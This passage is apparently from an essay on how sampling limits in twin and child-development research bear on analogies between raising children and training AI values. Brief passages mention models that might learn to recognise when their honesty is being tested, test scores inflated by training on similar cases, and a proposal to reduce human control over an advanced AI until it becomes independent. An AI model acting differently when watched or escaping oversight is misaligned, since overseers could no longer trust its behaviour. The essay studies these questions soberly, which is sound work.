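The behaviour geneticists McGue, Keyes and colleagues (2007) tested Stoolmiller's explanation in *The Environments of Adopted and Non-adopted Youth* by comparing 409 adoptive families with 208 non-adoptive ones. The adoptive families did vary less, by 41% for parents' antisocial behaviour and substance abuse and by 18% for socio-economic status. But adjusting for this did not change how much adoptive siblings resembled each other in delinquency, drug use or IQ.

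This is a serious reply because it used measurements of homes, whereas Stoolmiller had to rely partly on an assumption about which homes were missing. It shows that screening by adoption agencies probably explains little in that sample. The wider sampling problem remains, because the non-adoptive families were also volunteers from one American state, and few if any of them can have lived like subsistence farmers in Guinea-Bissau.

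In 2003 Eric Turkheimer and colleagues studied seven-year-old American twins, many of them from very poor homes. Among the poorest, the shared environment explained about 60% of the variance in IQ and genes almost none, while among the richest it was nearly the reverse. Elliot Tucker-Drob and Timothy Bates combined studies of this question in 2016 and found a similar but weaker pattern in the United States, and none in Western Europe or Australia. They suggested that the welfare state and more equal schooling may protect poor children there. If so, even a well-established estimate of heritability from one rich country may not hold in another.

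### Scarr and Baumrind

The best-known debate about what these findings mean for parents began in 1992, when Sandra Scarr published her presidential address to the Society for Research in Child Development. Scarr argued that ordinary differences between families have little effect on how children turn out, and that "good enough" parents do about as well by their children as exceptional ones. She excluded violent, abusive and neglectful homes from this claim, so her theory was consistent with what the Bucharest trial later found. People who cite her as showing that upbringing doesn't matter leave out this exclusion.

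Scarr's theory of why ordinary homes might matter so little was that genes partly determine what children experience. Plomin, a fellow behaviour geneticist, quotes the version she published with Kathleen McCartney in 1983. Parents who love reading give their children both their genes and a house full of books. A cheerful baby draws more smiles from adults, and older children choose friends and hobbies that suit them. If this is right, some of the genetic effects estimated in twin studies work through experience. A child inclined to read still needs books, and the inclination would matter much less in a village without them.

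Diana Baumrind, a psychologist known for her work on parenting styles, replied to Scarr in 1993 that the average environment is not good enough. She objected that Scarr had not defined the normal range precisely, and that many children live in conditions that are common but harmful. She also held that parents within the normal range differ in ways that matter, and worried that parents who believed they had little influence would try less hard. But her evidence that firm, warm parenting helps came mainly from correlations between parents and their biological children. Genes could explain those correlations, so behaviour geneticists had good reason to be unconvinced.

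Her objection about the normal range is harder to answer. A range based on American families would exclude the gahvora, which seems to do little lasting harm, and would include practices that are very unusual worldwide, such as a mother spending all day alone with one infant. To set the boundary, researchers need to know which conditions harm children, and they can't learn that from twin studies of families inside the range.

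Behaviour geneticists often accept this limit. Their estimates describe existing differences in a population, and most geneticists say that a heritable trait can still change when conditions change. Within that limit the findings are useful. Studies based on Scandinavian registers, which list nearly all the twins born in a country, also tend to find that the shared environment has modest effects on adult traits, so volunteering can't fully explain that result. A middle-class Danish couple choosing between two popular parenting styles probably shouldn't expect the choice to change their child's adult personality much.

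Twin studies outside the West offer some support for a broader claim, but the best evidence concerns height. *Genetic and environmental influences on height from infancy to early adulthood* combines 45 groups of twins from 20 countries, though only one group was African. Genetic differences explained a roughly similar share of the variation in Europe, East Asia, and North America and Australia combined. The shared environment mattered most in early childhood. A Western estimate of the heritability of height was therefore a reasonable guide to East Asia, but it did not show how much conditions could change people's height. South Korean women born in 1996 grew about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier, and genes could not explain so large a change in so few generations.

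## Arguments from human upbringing to AI training

Human beings are the only known example of a general intelligence that acquires human values, so people who want AI systems to have good values often look at how children develop theirs. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for comparing AI training to raising children, but warns against relying too much on the comparison. At least four arguments start from this comparison. They need different evidence about children, so the narrow samples in developmental psychology weaken some of them much more than others.

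### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pre-training, developers run it on an enormous collection of text, usually in random order. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. The penalty for a prediction is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token, so the penalty is 1 for a probability of 1/2 and 4 for a probability of 1/16. The trained model can continue almost any text in almost any author's style. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. They first train it on examples of good answers. People, or other models applying written principles, then judge which of its answers are better, and the developers adjust the model to make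 the preferred kind more likely. When people are the judges, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Aydin and colleagues stress that the model learns most of its patterns of reasoning, and whatever values the text contains, before post-training begins.

### The existence argument

In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope used diamonds to explain why human beings are worth studying. One exercise in their field is to design a mind that cares about real diamonds, and researchers had mostly approached it through idealized mathematical agents. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already care about diamonds. There must therefore be some causal explanation of how a mind comes to do so, whereas the mathematical approach might lead nowhere. Applied to caring about other people, the argument is:

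1. Some people care about others, including others who are much weaker than they are.
2. They came to care by learning during their own lives, with brains that evolution had equipped to learn.
3. Whatever has happened is possible.

Therefore a learning process can make an intelligent mind care about others, and researchers can study how.

Sampling bias barely affects this argument, because one caring person is enough to support it. It matters more when researchers try to work out which experiences made people caring. If they study only families in Boston, they can't separate the effects of experiences that always occur together there.

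Critics have objected that people treat each other well partly because they have roughly equal power. Most people are much less considerate towards animals, and someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent might never have learned to care about anyone. Defenders reply that some people do care about animals, and that engineers need to reproduce only one such mind, not the average one. They add that the principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft that can lift a ton, which no bird can do. This is a fair reply, but engineers had to understand those principles before they could build on them, and nobody yet has a comparable account of how people come to care. Turner and Pope accept this and consider it a reason to study that process more closely.

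Another objection is that twin studies find genetic influences on people's values, which seems to conflict with the claim that people learn them. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, holds that people develop their goals and preferences by learning. He also thinks their personalities depend a good deal on their genes and little on how their parents raised them, leaving aside flagrant abuse and neglect. These views are compatible if genes affect what a person finds rewarding. For example, two sisters may go to the same parties, and the one who enjoys company will come to value it more.

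The existence argument supports only a modest conclusion. Human learning starts with human rewards, such as the pleasure of company, and the argument doesn't show that anything similar happens when a program learns to predict text.

### The recipe argument

A more ambitious argument is that developers should copy what good parents and teachers do:

1. Certain features of upbringing, such as lessons in order of difficulty, taking part in social life and learning values early, help children acquire good values. *(Depends on which children researchers have studied.)*
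2. Developers can build matching features into a model's training.
3. Whatever helps a child in this way will also help a model.

Therefore developers who build in these features will get models with better values.

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that one might build a child-like machine and educate it instead of programming an adult mind, as Drechsler and Plump (2026) recount in *Formal Raising*. He divided the problem into a "child programme" and an "education process", and expected that the teacher might not fully understand what was going on inside the pupil.

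Aydin and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They compare present practice to putting lipstick on a pig, because developers add values only after the model has its abilities, and users can then get around those values fairly easily. They propose rewriting the training text so that a single "I" experiences all of it. Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, the "I" would remark that it is reading the book today. In other passages, the "I" would learn in conversation with a teacher or a kind grandfather. The text would also progress from simple to complex, from definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption to hard dilemmas in medicine or law. Existing models would do the rewriting. Aydin and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would find it hard to use its skills against its values, though they accept that the method may not be enough on its own.

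The evidence about children is weaker than the proposal needs. Aydin and colleagues call their ordering of the text "scaffolded", but the order is fixed, whereas the scaffolding that psychologists described in 1976 adjusts to the learner and is then withdrawn. The best-known experiment supporting that kind of scaffolding failed to replicate, and it was about a construction puzzle in any case. Aydin and colleagues also believe that empathy and trust come from taking part in interactions, not from watching them. That may be true, but children in some societies seem to learn language largely from speech they overhear, so researchers should check whether the same goes for values. The Bucharest trial is weak evidence for teaching values early, because it found that abandoned children benefit from moving to a family, which has little to do with when anyone taught them right from wrong.

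*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) proposes a different approach, called autonomy-supporting parenting, in which people gradually reduce their control over an advanced AI until it becomes independent, then negotiate with it. The choice of sample could change this recommendation. German mothers in the marshmallow study encouraged independence, while Nso mothers emphasized respect for hierarchy. In rural Turkey, according to figures Byrnes quotes in *Heritability*, parents valued obedience most (60%) and independence least (18%). Someone who started from Nso or Turkish families might well have recommended an obedience-supporting upbringing for AI, with about as much evidence that it works.

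It is also doubtful that whatever helps a child will help a model, partly because it isn't clear what counts as the same feature in upbringing and in training. In the proposed conversations with the grandfather, another model has already written both sides, and the new model learns to predict them. A child who is rude to her grandfather finds out how he reacts, but if the model predicts a rude reply, the grandfather's next line stays the same and the model is corrected towards the polite reply in the script. This is more like reading about a family than living in one, though it might still teach the model good manners.

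Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on the character of its model Claude, has also compared the work to parenting. She told Time magazine in January 2026 that it was like finding out that your six-year-old is "a kind of genius", because you would have to be honest with a child who would see through anything else. She was describing the principles behind *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. The document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, according to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

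The constitution's case for giving reasons doesn't depend on research about children. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to an experienced professional whom others trust to use judgment. They also think that judgment and a few well-understood rules generalize better than unexplained constraints. For example, if developers trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone discussed their feelings, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, Claude might generalize that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Researchers can test this claim on models, regardless of how children in any society respond to explanations.

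Even if a recipe works, someone has to choose the values. Drechsler and Plump accept that ethical priorities differ between cultures, and want developers to write them down in a form a computer can check. In their demonstration program, protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program compares telling the truth with lying, starting from the highest priority on which they differ, and ranks the lie higher. Another institution could change the numbers. Explicit numbers make disagreements easier to see, but someone still has to describe the situation correctly and decide whose numbers to use. The New Yorker's *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?* (2026) treats Anthropic's document as a sign that private companies are taking over a responsibility that used to belong to constitutional government. Better samples of children wouldn't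 settle that dispute, because they can show how people acquire values but not which values a model should have.

### The missing-scaffold argument

The same comparison can support a pessimistic conclusion:

1. Children can't acquire human values without a certain condition, such as a stable and affectionate caregiver. *(Depends on which children researchers have studied.)*
2. AI training lacks this condition.
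3. Whatever children need in order to acquire human values, an AI needs too.

Therefore AI systems trained in this way won't acquire human values.

This argument is a reconstruction and does not come from a particular author. Aydin and colleagues write that a child needs a stable environment to mature, which is close to the claim about children, but they use it to argue for a better way of training AI rather than to claim that training must fail.

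The argument assumes that children need a certain condition in their upbringing, but a researcher who has studied only societies where that condition is always present will never meet a child who could refute the claim. Before anyone described the Northern Aché, who do not sing lullabies to their infants, a psychologist could have supposed that infants need lullabies to become attached to other people. The strongest evidence on what children need comes from studies of children raised in institutions, and the results at age 18 covered intelligence and practical skills, not kindness or honesty.

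An argument that AI training lacks something every child needs must describe that thing narrowly enough for AI training to lack it and broadly enough for every child to need it. The narrow claim that children need to be sung to is easy to doubt, although language models clearly aren't sung to. The broader claim that children need other people to respond to what they do is much more plausible, but people also respond to what a model does when they judge its answers in post-training.

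Needs can also differ between kinds of learners, and even between species of animals. People need vitamin C in their food to avoid scurvy, but dogs don't because their bodies make it. Children may need an affectionate caregiver because they are born helpless and soon become frightened when left alone. An AI model might not have that need, or it might need something that every child has always had.

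### The dispensable-scaffold argument

An optimist could start from the variety of human childhoods instead:

1. Children raised in very different ways all acquire social values. *(Depends on which children researchers have studied, and on whether their measures of values are comparable.)*
2. If children acquire something under very different conditions, they don't need any of the conditions that differ.
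3. Whatever children can do without, an AI can do without too.

Therefore no particular scaffold matters for giving an AI social values.

This argument is also a reconstruction. The nearest thing to it is a rule of thumb, discussed by Byrnes in *Heritability*, that what parents do usually has little or no effect on their children's adult personality, intelligence or mental health. He thinks the rule is broadly right, but only for fairly common middle-class practices. Because of range restriction, twin and adoption studies can't test it beyond those practices. Byrnes also lists extreme neglect, severe poverty and entirely new styles of parenting as cases the rule doesn't cover. He doesn't conclude that an AI's surroundings are unimportant.

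To support the claim about children, researchers would need to study many kinds of upbringing and measure values in a comparable way. The fairness study in seven societies did some of this, but only one of the two kinds of refusal it measured appeared in all seven. A child's choices in an experiment can also be a poor guide to the child's generosity, as with the Fijian children and their sweets.

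The results also depend on what "social values" means. Nearly all children probably learn to care about some people and follow some rules, but upbringing matters a good deal to which rules and loyalties they acquire. *Heritability* cites studies in which growing up in the same family had a strong effect on religious affiliation and on which political party people identified with, though not on how liberal or conservative they were overall. These particulars matter to people who design AI systems, because they would not be satisfied with a model that had learned to be loyal to the wrong group.

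Even if no particular form of support is necessary, a child may still need at least one of several. Similarly, people can live mainly on rice, wheat or potatoes, but they need some staple food. Every child in the research had someone to feed them, talk near them and react to them, so the research provides no evidence about what happens to a learner that has none of this, however varied the childhoods were.

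### Byrnes on innate drives

In an online exchange with an advocate of raising AI systems like people, Byrnes raised a more basic objection to treating a model as a child. The advocate had asked readers to imagine an AI whose training resembled a human childhood in every relevant way. Byrnes replied that this already assumes a good deal about the AI. He suggested that a program that can only learn chess, if raised in a loving home, would look for a chessboard and play against itself for ten years. Children play with other children because they want to, and Byrnes thinks this desire comes mainly from the child's brain, not from the home. An AI without this desire won't have a human childhood. If programmers give it the desire, much of what the advocate credited to its upbringing comes from its design.

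Byrnes applied the same reasoning to a model that learns by prediction. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, but a model trained to predict what people around it will say next would learn when they tend to say it. If engineers gave the model an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it wouldn't help predict anyone's words. Byrnes also mentioned Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without a language to copy. He doubts that a model could create a language if its training had contained no human language.

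The advocate replied that a model trained on human text already has many human concepts without ever having had a body, so a body may be irrelevant. He proposed letting several models exchange messages while each learned from different text. This would favour honesty, he argued, because honest and informative models would be more useful to the others. Byrnes answered that this training starts with a huge amount of internet text, which no child reads before learning to talk, so the model would behave like a person because it had imitated people. He added that he knew of sociopaths who communicated as much as anyone else.

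Byrnes seems right that placing a model in a home wouldn't give it a childhood. But models might still acquire human values by imitation, and he called it "not a crazy hypothesis" that a model could come to behave like a child by imitating many children. Mossakowski and Grass grant that AI systems lack biological drives, but point out that the texts these systems learn from express human drives at second hand, including the ones behind hate speech and violence. A model could therefore pick up how people talk about caring for each other without any innate need for company. Whether it would keep acting that way in situations unlike anything in the text is a separate question.

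Another critic told Byrnes that innate rewards are only a starting point. Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food when they heard an unrelated sound, and in the same way a learner can come to want things that its designers never rewarded directly. Its goals would then depend heavily on its surroundings. Byrnes agreed that an AI's goals depend on both its rewards and its training environment, and said designers would have to plan the two together. But he thinks that no environment can make up for badly chosen rewards, and that every reward scheme published so far is a bad choice for a very capable AI.

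He also pointed out that animals unlearn such associations when the sound stops predicting food. Byrnes thinks people likewise keep adjusting to where they live now, which would help explain why their childhood home has so little effect on their adult personality. If an AI kept learning after its release, the effects of its careful early training might wear off too. This is a serious problem for the recipe argument, which assumes that early lessons last, though it matters less for a model whose weights stay fixed after training.

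In the same discussion, Byrnes conceded that culture can make a large difference. Identical twins have similar personalities even when raised in different towns in the same country. But he accepted that if Nelson Mandela's identical twin had lived his whole life among the Yanomami, an Indigenous people of the Amazon, the twin would probably have had quite different goals. Nearly all the evidence that parents matter little comes from comparisons within rich countries. If living in the Amazon can change a person's goals that much, those comparisons can't establish that surroundings in general matter little. The surroundings of an AI in training may differ from a home in a rich country far more than a Yanomami village does.

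The comparison with parents may also understate developers' influence. In *Heritability*, Byrnes argues that children actively choose whom to admire and copy, often a slightly older child rather than a parent, and may ignore their parents' advice altogether. A model in pre-training doesn't choose its text, and the training procedure adjusts it to whatever text developers supply.

### What a perfect sample would leave open

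Suppose researchers had studied every child who ever lived, with perfect measures and no skew towards any society. They would still have studied only human beings. Biologists write a trait as a function of the environment for a given set of genes, and the same idea can cover different kinds of learner:

*values = f(upbringing, learner)*

A complete record of human childhood would show what *f* is for human learners, but developers need to know what it is for language models. Reweighting the human data can't solve this transportability problem, because the type of learner probably changes the effect and the sample includes no language models.

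The recipe argument and both scaffold arguments rely on the premise that a finding about children also applies to AI. Better sampling can show whether the finding holds across different groups of children, but it can't supply evidence for that premise. If a condition doesn't have the same effect on children in Berlin and Delhi, there is little reason to expect it to have that effect on a computer program. Finding the same effect in a hundred very different societies is some reason to think it doesn't depend on the details of the surroundings, but it could still depend on something that all the children share.

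Twin studies can't show how much children rely on innate drives that they all share, because heritability measures only differences between people. *Heritability* gives the example of the number of arms a person has. Genes cause people to grow two arms, but the heritability of this trait can be low because most people with fewer than two lost an arm in an accident. Similarly, an innate interest in other people could be essential for acquiring values but hardly show up in a twin study if almost everyone has it. The heritability of kindness therefore can't establish whether kindness needs such a drive.

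Unusual children provide a little evidence about what the learner contributes. Some children show very little concern for others even though their parents are affectionate, which suggests that affection isn't enough to produce such concern in every kind of human brain. This is uncertain because parents also react to their children. Byrnes describes a study that found adoptive parents were harsher towards callous, unemotional children. The researchers thought harsh parenting had shaped the children, while Byrnes thinks the parents were responding to how the children already behaved. Either way, these children are much more like other children than like a language model.

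### Experiments on models

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by experimenting on models. They can train two copies of a model that differ in a single respect. Doing this with children would be unethical, and an exact match would be impossible. Researchers can also leave something out of a model's training completely to test whether it is necessary, instead of relying on cases of accidental deprivation or institutional neglect.

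*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments of this kind on older Claude models at Anthropic. After the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, although advising someone else is quite different from being tempted oneself. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits of its behaviour.

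This supports the view of Askell and colleagues that a model learns more from understanding why it should act in a certain way than from practising the right answers. It also shows that test results can mislead. A developer who had looked only at the test would have thought that practising on similar cases had improved the model's behaviour in general, just as a teacher might take a coached pupil's exam mark as a sign of wider understanding.

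Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Askell and colleagues, however, had written that training on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how Claude understands itself. Both can be true if some lessons spread widely and others hardly at all. Developers would then need to know in advance which lessons will spread, and the comparison with children doesn't help much with that.

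A few experiments bear directly on the timing of value training. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues (2023), whose work Aydin and colleagues cite as an encouraging start, trained small models from scratch to avoid offensive language, leaked personal details and badly formatted code. The most successful method was to label each piece of text as good or bad during pre-training, then ask the finished model for the good kind. This cut the rate of unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and worked much better than ordinary pre-training followed by correction. Early training therefore had an advantage here, but unlike a sheltered child, the models were exposed to the bad text along with the good and learned to tell them apart. Avoiding offensive language is also a much narrower goal than having good values.

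Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to values by changing how AI was portrayed in models' training data. They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), adding documents for some of them in which AI systems behaved well. With these documents, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced the difference but didn't remove it, which is some evidence that early training data can have a lasting effect on a model.

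The case for ordering text by difficulty looks weaker. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, teams trained language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly the amount a child might encounter by early adolescence. Many teams tried ordering the text from simple to complex. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organized the challenge, concluded that these attempts were largely unsuccessful, though some brought modest improvements. The challenge tested knowledge of language, not values, so a gradual introduction to ethics might still be useful. But the analogy with a child who learns to count before doing advanced mathematics had made the idea seem more certain to work than it was.

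Aydin and colleagues offered their proposal as food for thought and did not test it, but a small test would be affordable. Their plan changes the training text in four ways, by adding a first-person view, lived experience, social interaction and a gradual order. Each change can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. A laboratory could train a small model on each combination, give all the models the same post-training, and see which ones users find hardest to misuse. Unlike the Bucharest trial, this experiment could separate the effects of the changes, at least in small models.

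Experiments on AI models also have a sampling problem. A laboratory usually tests the models it has, which may be small, old or all from one company, and wants to draw conclusions about larger models that don't exist yet. A method that makes a small model more honest might have no effect on a more capable one, or might only teach it to recognize when someone is testing its honesty. Researchers can check whether a result generalizes by repeating the experiment on models of different sizes and from different developers, which is much easier than repeating a study of children on another continent.
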